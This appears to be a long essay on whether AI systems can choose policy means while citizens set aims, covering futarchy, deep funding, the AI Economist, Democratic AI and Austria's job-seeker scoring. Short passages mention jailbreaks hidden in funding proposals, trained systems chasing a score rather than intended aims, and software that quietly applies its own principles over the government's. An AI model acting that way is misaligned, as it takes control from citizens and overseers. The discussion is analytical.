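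Herzog (2024), in *Citizen Knowledge*, is less confident that anyone can separate aims from means. She discusses the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, while the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Herzog notes that the first repair may fail or cause a new problem, and that a better one may cost more. The wearer then has to decide what a comfortable shoe is worth, which she could not have done before she knew the price. Pragmatists such as Henry Richardson go further and argue that people work out their aims and means together.

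Christiano can accept the shoe example, since he already says that citizens must settle the trade-offs. But he then needs a way for experts to bring new trade-offs back to citizens, because an expert who settles one alone has changed the aims, if only slightly.

### How institutions keep experts competent and faithful

*The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015), another article from the Rijeka symposium, describes the four mechanisms Christiano relies on to constrain experts.

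Citizens can trust experts out of solidarity when the experts share their political aims and come from a similar background, as a union member might trust the union's economist. Competition is another safeguard, because experts who work for rival parties look for evidence that their opponents have ignored. Sanctions are a third, since experts who are careless or disloyal can lose their reputations and their posts.

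The remaining mechanism, overlapping understanding, depends on people who know part of a field. An economist can explain most of a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain some of it to a politician or a well-informed journalist, who can explain the gist to voters. The voters never learn the theory, but they get some idea of the reasons for and against the policy. The people in between can also notice if an expert is bluffing.

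Christiano also wants expertise to act as a filter, so that politicians may choose among the theories that the relevant experts take seriously but should not base policy on one that those experts have rejected. Suppose a party promises to halve child poverty by changing welfare benefits. Its economists design the plan, and the other parties' economists challenge its forecasts. If nearly all the economists on both sides conclude that the plan would make more children poor, the party should have to drop it.

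The safeguards are weakest when a whole field makes the same mistake. Rival economists who learned the same wrong theory will not correct each other, and the filter will block the critics who are right. Holst and Molander note that agreement among experts is good evidence only if the experts reached their conclusions independently. Politicians may also ignore the filter. Ivanković mentions policymaking research suggesting that parties can keep their core policy beliefs even after the science has changed.

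Brennan thinks voters couldn't tell whether Christiano's division of labor was working. A yacht owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But suppose voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles. The party may have failed, or it may have prevented something worse. To find out, voters would need either the social science that Christiano says they lack or to pick experts who could judge the party for them. If they were good at that, Brennan says, they probably wouldn't have needed the division of labor.

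Christiano answers part of this. Voters don't need to judge the theory themselves if someone warns them when a party relies on ideas that experts in the field consider seriously deficient, and rival experts have good reasons to do so. Noticing a scandal among economists takes far less knowledge than doing economics, so Brennan is wrong to treat the two as almost the same skill. But these warnings cover only gross failures. Voters won't learn from them which of two respectable policies would have created more jobs, or whether their party chose the one that suited its donors.

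### Citizens who cannot tell whether they rule

The original version of Christiano's theory required only that the system reliably pursue citizens' aims, not that citizens know whether anyone was pursuing them. Prijić-Samaržija objects that this requires blind trust, because citizens would have to obey decisions they didn't understand, without any reason of their own to think the decisions were good.

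She wants citizens to have evidence about the experts and the procedures, such as the experts' honesty, the reputation of their institutions, and whether competition and sanctions really operate. She doesn't ask citizens to learn the experts' subjects, which even scientists in neighboring fields can't do. An expert's authority would then come from the citizens' own judgment that relying on the expert is more reasonable than relying on themselves. She thinks decisions made this way are better justified, even if the extra evidence doesn't improve their content.

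Christiano conceded that citizens need a "reasonable basis of confidence" that the system is pursuing their aims, and a way to respond when they lose that confidence. He had resisted this because he thought it would require citizens to know too much, but Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that the mechanisms that keep experts honest can also reassure citizens. By 2019 he was calling citizens' control "highly incomplete" if they were not aware that the system was pursuing their aims.

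Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, made a related objection to a wider range of theories in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that people do not govern themselves if they have to defer blindly to others' decisions, however good those decisions are. In her view, citizens can delegate a great deal, but they must keep some control over the people who decide and be able to contest the results. This is a stricter test than Prijić-Samaržija's. A patient may have excellent evidence that her surgeon is reliable, but if she can't refuse the operation, she isn't in charge of her treatment. Christiano's requirement that citizens be able to respond partly meets Lafont's objection, though he says little about what the response would be.

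### Holding experts to account

Holst and Molander begin with checks on how experts behave. Laws and guidelines can direct experts to use scientific methods where possible, give arguments for their conclusions and publish the background material. Governments can also review how well experts performed and stop appointing those who did badly or who have a stake in the matter.

Other checks apply to the experts' judgments. Economists should have to answer other economists, then experts in other fields, officials, the legislature and the public. Holst and Molander think it is especially important to make experts say what they don't know, because they are often overconfident and may overlook the value judgments in a problem.

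Holst and Molander also want to improve the conditions in which experts work. They regard reports by a single author as risky because a person working alone tends to look for arguments that support what she already believes. Groups make this mistake less often, but only if their members think differently enough to avoid groupthink.

Holst and Molander compared their proposals with the European Commission's rules on expert advice to see whether the proposals were realistic. Under those rules, experts are already expected to point out uncertainty and disagreement, and the Commission can exclude people with conflicts of interest. This suggests that governments could adopt such checks, but Holst and Molander looked only at the written rules and warn that practice may be worse.

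Some of the checks also conflict. Publicity helps citizens catch mistakes, but it can make experts argue less carefully or less honestly. Adding laypeople to a committee may correct the experts' biases, or it may give weight to bad arguments. Holst and Molander conclude that governments can reduce the knowledge gap between experts and everyone else, but cannot remove it.

### Herzog's partnership

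Herzog thinks accountability has limits that better rules won't overcome. Scientists make value judgments throughout their work, and nobody could review them all without repeating the research. In a narrow field, the only people competent to judge a colleague may be her friends or her rivals. Controlling experts through numerical indicators can turn into box-ticking that wastes their time and weakens their motivation.

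Demands for accountability can also be dishonest. In 2009 someone leaked emails by climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, claiming to hold the researchers to account. Quotations taken out of context made it look as if they had manipulated data.

Herzog therefore wants experts and society to form a partnership based on trust as well as checks. Her idea of trust comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who distinguished it from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbors, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but not betrayed. A doctor who neglects a patient betrays her, because she entrusted her health to the doctor, who accepted the responsibility.

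In this partnership, expert communities must keep their members' knowledge up to date, protect dissenters, expose fakes, and warn the public about dangers they discover. Society must give them enough money and independence to do this. Citizens also help decide what experts should study, and the two groups keep talking as new trade-offs appear. This goes beyond Christiano's original account, in which citizens choose the aims and the rest of the system carries them out.

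A sense of duty can influence decisions that no inspector will see, which is an advantage over formal checks. But citizens may find it hard to tell a conscientious profession from one that merely talks about its ethics. Herzog acknowledges that professions have often excluded outsiders and used their privileges for their own benefit. She keeps legal sanctions as a last resort. The partnership would need those sanctions, along with the evidence that Prijić-Samaržija wants citizens to have.

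### What a chooser of means must do

These criticisms leave much of Christiano's argument standing, but they add to what citizens can demand. Whoever chooses the means, whether a legislator, an economist or an AI system, has to meet the following conditions:

- It pursues the aims that citizens have set and respects the constraints. For Christiano, these include equal political and liberal rights and a basic economic minimum, which even a majority may not take away.
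- It knows enough to find good means, and does not rely on theories that the relevant experts have rejected.
- It returns to citizens or their representatives when it meets an important trade-off that they have not settled.
- It does not steer citizens toward particular aims by the way it presents the options.
- Other people understand enough of its work to find mistakes, and some of them are independent of it and have a reason to look.
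- Citizens have evidence that it is competent and faithful, and they find out when it stops being so.
- Citizens or their representatives can overrule it, and can replace it if it keeps failing.
- It can be trusted with the decisions that nobody will check.

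## Extending the argument from expert officials to AI systems

Christiano was writing about human experts, but none of his four premises requires a human to choose the means. Other writers have proposed leaving that choice to a betting market, competing AI models or a single AI system, while citizens keep control of the aims.

### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy*, argues that democracies often adopt harmful policies even though somebody knew better. He doesn't want to put experts in charge, because they might rule for their own benefit. He would let anyone bet on what a policy will do, and let the bets decide:

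1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might combine average income with health, leisure and the state of the environment.
2. When someone proposes a policy, such as a carbon tax, two betting markets open. Traders in one bet on what national welfare will be if the tax passes, and traders in the other bet on what it will be if the tax fails.
3. If the estimate in the first market is clearly higher, the tax becomes law.
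4. The organizers call off the bets in the other market and return everyone's money.
5. Some years later, officials measure national welfare, and the remaining bets pay out.

Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 100 and each contract pays a dollar per point. If contracts trade at $62 in the first market and $59 in the second, traders expect welfare to be three points higher with the tax. An economist who expects 66 points with the tax can buy at $62 for an expected profit of $4 per contract, and her buying pushes the price toward her estimate. Traders who know little tend to lose money and leave. Nobody has to identify the experts beforehand, which Brennan thought voters couldn't do.

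The gap between the two prices may differ from the effect of the policy. If a government passed emergency spending only in recessions, welfare would be lower in the years with the spending even if the spending helped, and traders would price the contracts accordingly. Hanson's rule weakens this link between economic conditions and adoption because a policy's adoption depends only on the prices. But news that breaks before the decision can still affect both the prices and the country's prospects.

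Hanson's evidence is that betting markets do well against other forecasters. For example, they have predicted US elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. Traders in such markets soon find out whether they were right and get many chances to learn. But a bet on national welfare might take years to settle, and by then many other things will have changed.

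The representatives' part is also harder than it looks, because a single number has to reflect everything the country cares about. Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, allows the measure to count some actions as good or bad in themselves, so a country could give a lower score to a policy that relied on torture, however well it worked. The paper also calls for independent agencies to measure welfare, presumably because anyone who could alter the figures could make money from them.

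### Buterin's engine and steering wheel

Few people would study a town's parking rules for the sake of a small bet, but an AI system could do it cheaply. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sees this as a way to keep inattentive voters from undermining group decisions. In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, a February 2025 essay on his website, he suggests that people make a small number of careful judgments, perhaps a few hundred bits of information in all. AI systems would then make a huge number of decisions, using those judgments as their objective function. One version is futarchy with AI traders.

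Another version, deep funding, divides money among open-source software projects according to how much each has contributed to the others. There are far too many links between projects for people to assess them all, so anyone may submit a complete set of estimates, usually produced by an AI model, while a human jury compares a small sample of projects. The organizers favor the submissions that best match the jury's answers. Since entrants don't know which projects the jury will compare, they have to predict its judgment of all of them.

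*Deep Funding*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives an example of what goes wrong without such a system. In one funding round, an analytics dashboard received as much money as Protocol Guild, which represents all the main software that runs Ethereum.

Buterin doesn't want one AI model to hand out the money. In September 2025, ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reported that he expected applicants to fill their proposals with jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In an open competition, a model manipulated this way should match the jury's judgments less closely and lose influence to other models.

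The design keeps human judgment in charge only if the jury answers the questions that matter. Jurors who compare two projects decide as they go what counts as a contribution, though no one has voted on it. Citizens would also need some say over who sits on the jury.

Buterin has since proposed using AI to choose aims as well. According to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post promoting a rival voting system, he suggested in February 2026 that personal AI agents could vote on behalf of members of blockchain organizations, after learning from their past actions. This might be better than not voting, but each agent would be guessing what its owner wants. If a government used AI both to infer citizens' aims and to choose the means, a mistaken guess could become policy without any citizen noticing.

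### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers the more extreme case of a single system that nobody understands. He imagines that a society finds a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it beats human experts and makes no major errors, but no one can work out how it does this.

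Sætra argues that society should use such a box, on three premises. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and finding those values is the first task of politics. Society should then adopt the policies that best fit those values. He supposes that AI will be better than people at finding these policies in some areas. He doesn't think AI could do this in 2020, and says his argument is void until it can.

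He then answers five objections:

- **People need politics to flourish.** Most people take little part in politics now, and a debate about values would be easier to join than one about policy details.
- **A government is legitimate only if people take part in it.** They still would, by deciding the direction of society. They would also be equal in having no say over the details.
- **Machines aren't moral, so they shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing.** This would rule out even the software that helps a car brake. What matters is that some human is responsible.
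- **Nobody would understand the decisions.** Politicians already rely on economists whose reasoning they can't follow, and people can judge a policy by its results.
- **Nobody would be accountable.** The law could hold the system's makers responsible, or a human council could supervise it.

Sætra's answer about understanding is the least convincing. Voters can't easily judge a tax policy by its results, for the same reason they couldn't tell whether Brennan's Full Employment Party had failed. The philosopher John Danaher adds that putting up with some opacity today is no reason to accept more. Sætra replies that AI only has to improve on the present system, and that he would welcome more efficient government if nothing else got worse. But citizens may well get better results while understanding less about how they are governed, and they can't use his test to decide whether to accept that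 trade.

He is more cautious about systems people have built. Their makers usually want to earn a profit, and many models trained on normal behavior failed when Covid-19 changed how people behaved. He therefore requires supervision, a way for people to step in, and a backup. Citizens must also keep democratic control of society's core values.

### An AI that searches for taxes

Economists have long tried to find the tax rates that best balance equality against people's incentive to work. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in a simulation. Simulated workers learned to balance after-tax income against the effort of working, while an AI planner learned which tax rates produced the most social welfare, given how the workers responded.

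Each simulation had 4 or 10 workers on a small grid, where they gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. Some workers earned more per house than others. Each simulation lasted ten tax years. The planner set a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers.

Zheng and colleagues tried two definitions of social welfare. One was the product of equality and productivity, so a society that scored zero on either would score zero overall. The other was an average of the workers' wellbeing, with more weight given to those with low incomes. They compared the planner's taxes with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, a version of US federal income tax, and no tax.

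In a simpler economy where each worker made a single choice, the planner set almost the same tax rates as Saez's formula, which economic theory shows to be optimal there. On the grid with four workers, it outperformed the formula by more than 12% on equality times productivity and by more than 8% on weighted wellbeing. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. It achieved these gains even though high earners had learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

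The winning tax schedules were odd. In one setting, the planner charged the highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, and low rates just above and below that range. Zheng and colleagues could not explain its schedules intuitively. A politician defending them could say little except that they did best in the simulation.

The choice of aim also affected which taxes scored well. Saez's formula always beat the US-style tax on weighted wellbeing, but the US-style tax often won on equality times productivity. In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner raised equality by 47% and cut productivity by 11% compared with no tax. Voters could reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off was worth it.

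Zheng and colleagues said that their results were not ready to be used as real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking also depends on people responding only in ways the simulation allows. The simulated workers could shift income between years, for example, but couldn't emigrate or vote the planner out.

### An AI that designs a rule to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with real people. Four players received coins in each round, and usually one player got more than the other three. They could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among the players. If everyone got an equal share, selfish players could keep their own coins and still benefit from what the others put in.

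The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played. They then trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for the remaining rounds.

The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against a rule that paid people in proportion to what they had put in. It won 54.5% overall against its closest rival, which paid people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything received as much as a rich one who did the same. When starting wealth was most unequal, these two rules were about equally popular. The AI's rule resembled this rival but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed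 less than about half of their coins.

New players also preferred the AI's rule to those of human designers, by 62.4% to 37.6%, without knowing which rule came from a person. The designers were 61 former players whom Koster and colleagues had trained for about an hour to divide the fund and paid for each vote they won. These designers had given poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

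The division of labor here differs from Christiano's because the players never set an aim such as equality or growth. Koster and colleagues gave the AI the aim of winning votes, and the players judged its means after living under them. This avoids asking people to define fairness in advance, but Koster and colleagues acknowledge that it could also let a majority enrich itself at a minority's expense. They suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective function. They also say that the experiment is no argument for "AI government", and that elected people should decide which policies to implement.

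The researchers called their method "Democratic AI". The players had a real vote, but only between two rules that someone else had chosen. According to a University of Oslo page about his work, Sætra later joined two colleagues in warning that careless use of phrases like "Democratic AI" dilutes the idea of democracy.

### Simulated citizens who can talk

More recent work has replaced the specially trained workers with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues gave each simulated worker a written persona based on US census statistics, and had another language model propose the taxes. With up to 100 workers, that model's taxes produced more welfare than Saez's formula, and regular votes among the workers raised welfare further. These simulated workers can differ in ways that are hard to put into an equation, such as whether they think a tax is fair.

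Language models make simulation results easy to overrate. A model can give a plausible account of how a plumber in Ohio would respond to a tax increase, but someone still has to compare that account with what plumbers actually do. In their review of the field, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that such results are only as good as the model of the economy and its fit to the data.

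Other researchers have designed AI systems that show officials the trade-offs between competing values instead of reducing those values to one score. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes one for dividing health resources in Thailand, which leaves the choice to officials. One condition for an AI that chooses means is that it return unsettled trade-offs to citizens or their representatives, and this system meets it. But somebody still has to decide which trade-offs are important enough to show.

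### A tax system that keeps experimenting

The tax system that Mökander and Schroeder imagine would go further than any of these experiments, because it would test tax changes on the actual population. Nearly all payments would have to be digital, and the system would need detailed data on how individuals respond to each change, which even Sweden doesn't have yet.

Mökander and Schroeder find three tensions that would remain even if the system worked as intended.

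A system built only to reduce inequality would neglect other political values, such as people's freedom to use their own resources as they choose. Designers could reduce this problem by adding those values to the objective function, but that would require agreement on how much each value counts.

The system would also treat taxpayers as instruments, using them as a source of revenue and measuring their responses, whereas many people see their taxes as a contribution to society and to each other. Mökander and Schroeder cite research by Steinmo and John D'Attoma finding that people are more willing to obey the law where rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. If an experiment kept changing tax rates, people might become less willing to comply.

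The last tension is the most serious for Christiano's argument, because the system could influence the aims it was supposed to take from citizens. It would learn how to change people's attitudes as well as their behavior. Suppose it found that people accept higher taxes after a year of barely noticeable increases. Voters might then approve of the policy at the next election partly because the system had prepared them to. Any government can do this, but few could test as many approaches on as many people as the system could.

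These tensions arise when the system works as intended, so better engineering won't remove them. Mökander and Schroeder do see one large benefit. Politicians can promise fairness without defining it, but someone has to write down an aim before an AI system can optimize it, and citizens can then argue about its content.

### Competence and outside checks

AI's strongest advantage over officials is that it can consider more options. Zheng and colleagues' method compared billions of economic designs, more than any finance ministry could. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but they are easiest to trust when someone can quickly check their answers, and a tax reform can rarely be checked quickly.

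Outsiders can examine an AI system in ways they can't examine an official. An auditor can give the system a thousand invented benefit claims, change one fact at a time and see when the decision changes. Designers can also choose simpler systems. Koster and colleagues gave theirs no memory so that they could draw its whole rule on a two-dimensional chart.

Someone has to check the means that AI chooses. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* describes a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to increase employment. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations, but they questioned fewer than 1% of them. That figure alone doesn't show whether the recommendations were excellent or the clerks had stopped checking. Christiano's chain of people who each understand part of a subject also weakens if agencies dismiss their own experts.

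### Rivals that share a model

AI could greatly reduce the cost of the rival expertise that Christiano relies on. A small party or a tenants' union that can't afford an economist could ask an AI system to look for flaws in the government's housing plan.

If the housing ministry, the auditors and the tenants' union all use the same AI model, they may overlook the same flaw and take their agreement as confirmation. Human experts can share a blind spot too, but they don't all change their views at once, whereas a single software update can change the advice all three bodies receive. Such an update can also fix an error everywhere at once, which is much harder to do with officials.

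A shared algorithm can cause harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in 2021 with a mathematical model of employers choosing among the same applicants. When employers judge independently, one may hire a good candidate whom another has overlooked. When they all use one algorithm, they overlook the same people, and the average quality of hiring can fall. If several public agencies shared an algorithm, a single error could cause someone who depends on them to lose a benefit, a license and a place in public housing at once.

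In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) objects to a future of data centers full of copies of the same AI. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring agencies that check each other to use models from different developers. Those models might still share flaws if their developers trained them on much the same data.

### Loyalty

An official may want a promotion, a job in industry or a victory for a particular party. Sætra considers it an advantage that power can't corrupt an AI system's moral character, because it has none. An AI system also doesn't need a salary and has no relatives whose companies it might favor.

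Replacing officials with AI systems removes some reasons for disloyalty but not others. The company that builds the system has interests of its own. Training can also produce a system that pursues a high score instead of what its designers wanted, and nobody can yet reliably confirm what aims a trained system has. Officials' loyalty is hard to confirm too, but an official who serves a donor usually has colleagues who might report it.

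An AI system can produce good results without following the principles the government chose. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp 2021) describes a hypothetical company that supplies software for important public decisions. Its chief executive understands social questions better than anyone in government, and she has the software apply sounder principles than the ones the government ordered. The public is better off but doesn't know it is living under her principles. This is no problem if democracy matters only for its results, but if citizens have a right to govern themselves, she has taken some of that right away.

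### Someone to sanction

An AI system can't be punished the way an economist can, so the people who build, buy and use it have to face the threat of punishment instead.

In an example from Loi and Spielkamp, a public employee uses software to rank job applicants because her managers encourage it and leave her no time for anything else. Nobody has told her that the software is unsuitable for this post. She can honestly explain why she relied on it, but her explanation is of little use to a rejected applicant, who may have no right to question her managers or the company that made the software. Punishing her would leave the cause of the mistake in place.

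Sætra's suggestions would target the sanctions better. A company that is liable for bad decisions has a reason to prevent them, and a council with the power to withdraw a system could act without first proving who was at fault. Withdrawing a system may be easier than dismissing an official, since software has no employment rights. But the agency needs a replacement, and if the staff who once did the work have left, it may have to keep using a system it no longer trusts.

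## Value judgments in objective functions, weights and thresholds

An AI system could be more competent than the officials it replaced, and easy to switch off, and still have to work from an aim that leaves most of its objective function blank. Someone has to fill in the rest. A short argument holds that whoever does so is making policy:

1. A stated aim seldom fixes a single objective function, set of weights or threshold.
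2. Different choices help and harm different people.
3. Facts alone do not select among them.
4. Making such choices for everyone is making policy.

So AI administration makes policy, whether a vendor's engineer sets the weights, an agency analyst does, or an AI agent does while interpreting an official's typed instruction. If this argument is sound, Christiano was wrong to assume that people who choose the means leave the direction of society to citizens, at least when nobody has authorized their choices.

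### Two plans for the same ambulances

Suppose a city asks for faster ambulances, and its software finds two ways to station the existing vehicles. The center has 90% of the residents and the outskirts have 10%. Within each area, everyone waits equally long, and all residents are equally likely to call.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the center | 6 minutes | 7.5 minutes | A |
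| Wait in the outskirts | 16 minutes | 10 minutes | B |
| Average wait | 7.0 minutes | 7.75 minutes | A |
| Longest wait | 16 minutes | 10 minutes | B |
| Share of residents reached within 7 minutes | 90% | 0% | A |
| Share of residents reached within 10 minutes | 90% | 100% | B |

Plan A's average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 16 = 7.0, and plan B's is 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.75. "Faster" could refer to any of the last four rows, and changing the performance target from 10 minutes to 7 reverses the result.

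The city could also give extra weight to waiting in the outskirts. If a minute there counts *w* times as much as a minute in the center, plan A scores 5.4 + 1.6*w* and plan B scores 6.75 + *w*, where lower is better. Plan B scores better once *w* is greater than 2.25. An ordinary average sets *w* at 1. That is also a value judgment, but it is easy to miss because no weight appears in the formula.

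People could disagree about whether the average is neutral. It counts every person's minutes equally, but a resident of the outskirts could object that her sixteenth minute of waiting is more dangerous than anyone's seventh. Doctors could estimate how many people would die under each plan, and the city could then count deaths instead of minutes. If they predicted one fewer death each year under plan A, the city would still have to decide whether saving that life justifies leaving the same tenth of its residents at greater risk every year.

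Some comparisons need almost no value judgment. If the software found a plan C that got crews to the center in 5.9 minutes and the outskirts in 9, at the same cost, nobody would have a reason to prefer A or B. An AI system can help a lot by finding such plans and discarding the ones they beat. But the more things the city cares about, such as cost, noise and the crews' hours, the less often one plan beats another on all of them.

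### When to accuse someone

A threshold involves a similar judgment. Suppose software estimates the probability *p* that a benefit claimant is committing fraud. Let *F* be the cost of accusing an innocent person and *M* the cost of missing a guilty one. If the agency makes the accusation, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it leaves the claimant alone, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Accusing is the cheaper option when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which is the same as:

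*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation and a missed offender are equally bad, the agency should act when the estimated probability of guilt is above 0.5. If a false accusation is nine times worse, the threshold should be 0.9. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which gives a threshold of about 0.91.

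If a thousand claimants each have a 60% probability of fraud, an agency with a threshold of 0.5 accuses all of them, about 400 wrongly. With a threshold of 0.9 it accuses nobody, and about 600 people keep money they weren't entitled to. The agency cannot determine which result is worse by collecting more data about fraud. Governments have made such mistakes on a large scale, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money that many welfare recipients did not owe.

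The formula can also be used to infer how an agency weighs the two errors from the threshold it uses. An agency that acts at a probability of 0.75 is behaving as if a false accusation were three times as bad as a missed fraud, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. But the formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that only expected harm matters. Some people would object to punishing anyone on statistical evidence alone, however high the probability, and would want the city to have a constraint against it as well as a threshold.

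### Health costs as a measure of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when a developer chose a bad proxy. American hospitals and insurers offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to find them. One widely used product ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, which seemed reasonable because sick people usually cost more.

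But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software automatically selected for the program. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had the same chance of being selected.

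The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so better forecasts would not have helped. The researchers then trained new models on the same records and changed only what the models predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the models predicted cost and 26.7% Black when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. New York State regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate.

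This was partly a factual mistake. If the aim was to help the sickest patients, cost was a poor proxy, as research showed. But the programs also existed to save money, and someone who cared mainly about savings might still want to predict costs. The aim of managing "high-risk" patients covered both purposes, and the developer's choice to predict costs favored saving money.

### Austria's scores for job seekers

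Austria's public employment service, the AMS, had to make nearly all of these choices when it built a scoring system. By law, it must match workers with jobs as fully, economically and sustainably as it can, and offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment. The law leaves open whom to help first when money is short. The service could favor those most likely to stay unemployed, or those who would gain the most per euro spent.

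Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed its answer from official documents. The software sorted people into three groups:

- **High prospects:** more than a 66% chance of working for at least three months out of the next seven.
- **Low prospects:** less than a 25% chance of working for at least six months out of the next two years.
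- **Medium prospects:** everyone else.

The AMS planned to concentrate its spending on the medium group because, in its experience, expensive programs did little for the other two groups. Accounts differ on what the low group would have lost. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, write that outside providers would have taken over this group and the AMS would have given it no support measures. According to the trade news site PPC Land, which draws on court documents, the low group kept access to 90–95% of the measures and lost only expensive specialized training.

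The AMS and its contractor, Synthesis, gave two explanations of the cut-offs. Synthesis first reported that it had chosen the cut-offs that maximized the share of successful job seekers the model identified correctly plus the share of unsuccessful ones it identified correctly. The AMS later told Austria's equal-treatment ombud that it had set the cut-offs so that most mistakes would put people in the medium group, where they would get help.

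A citizen could argue with the second explanation. The first also contains a value judgment, although it sounds purely technical. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the rule puts the cut-off at the share of all job seekers who find work. In a year when 60% of them do, the cut-off is 60%, which treats wrongly withholding help as 1.5 times as bad as wrongly giving it. In a year when 80% do, the ratio rises to four. The relative weight of the two mistakes would therefore depend on the labor market. The actual cut-off of 66% implies that wrongly withholding help is about twice as bad.

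The AMS also chose the periods of seven months and two years without publishing a reason, and the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticized it for this. In the model, care duties lowered a woman's score but not a man's. The president of the AMS defended this by saying that caring for someone had little effect on men's job prospects. That may be true, but an accurate prediction doesn't settle whether the state should treat a mother and a father in the same situation differently.

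Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt a simplified version of the model from its published coefficients and tested it on records of job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. It misclassified about a third of them. Only 15% of those who found work had scored above 66%, so the AMS would have offered support to the other 85%, who managed without it. Of those who did not find work, only 7% had scored above 66% and would have missed out on support they needed. A lower cut-off would have saved the AMS money but left more people without help.

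The mistakes also differed between women and men. In the Viennese data, the model tended to overrate young women, although critics had worried that it would underrate women because an example published by Synthesis subtracted 0.14 from a woman's total score. Among people who failed to find work, the rate of wrongly high ratings was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, and a high rating meant less help. The test covered only about 200 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

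### What the Austrian courts decided

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system with effect from the start of 2021, because it found that the system lacked a sufficient legal basis. A federal court lifted the ban that December. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, then overturned that judgment. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision if it largely determines which group a person is placed in, even if an adviser makes the final decision. The lower court had to find out how advisers used the scores in practice.

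On September 1, 2025, the lower court again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, the judges found that advisers interviewed every job seeker before assessing them and had to correct the score if they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite a correction. The authority could still file an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

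The AMS won in court too late to use the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything in the autumn of 2020 and lost nearly all of the roughly 2.5 million euros it had invested. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, doesn't plan to revive the project and said that anyone building it today would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

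The dispute was largely about whether a person or a machine decided each case, which matters to the job seeker but has little bearing on who made the policy. An adviser who corrects a score moves one person into another group, but she can't change the 66% cut-off or what each group receives. Parliament had not chosen these either. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the law's general description of the service's task was enough to permit the data processing, and that more specific legal authority was necessary only if the score was itself the decision.

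### Policy made by programmers and buyers

Programmers can change a legislature's rules when they turn them into code, even when those rules are detailed. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes a benefits system in Colorado in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law.

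Citron points out that an American agency usually has to announce a new rule and invite public comments before adopting it. Programmers who accidentally altered a rule skipped both steps, and caseworkers went on applying the altered version. Her examples differ from the Austrian cut-offs because Colorado's law specified the correct rule, so a lawyer could find the mistake by comparing the code with the law. That check isn't possible where the law doesn't specify a rule.

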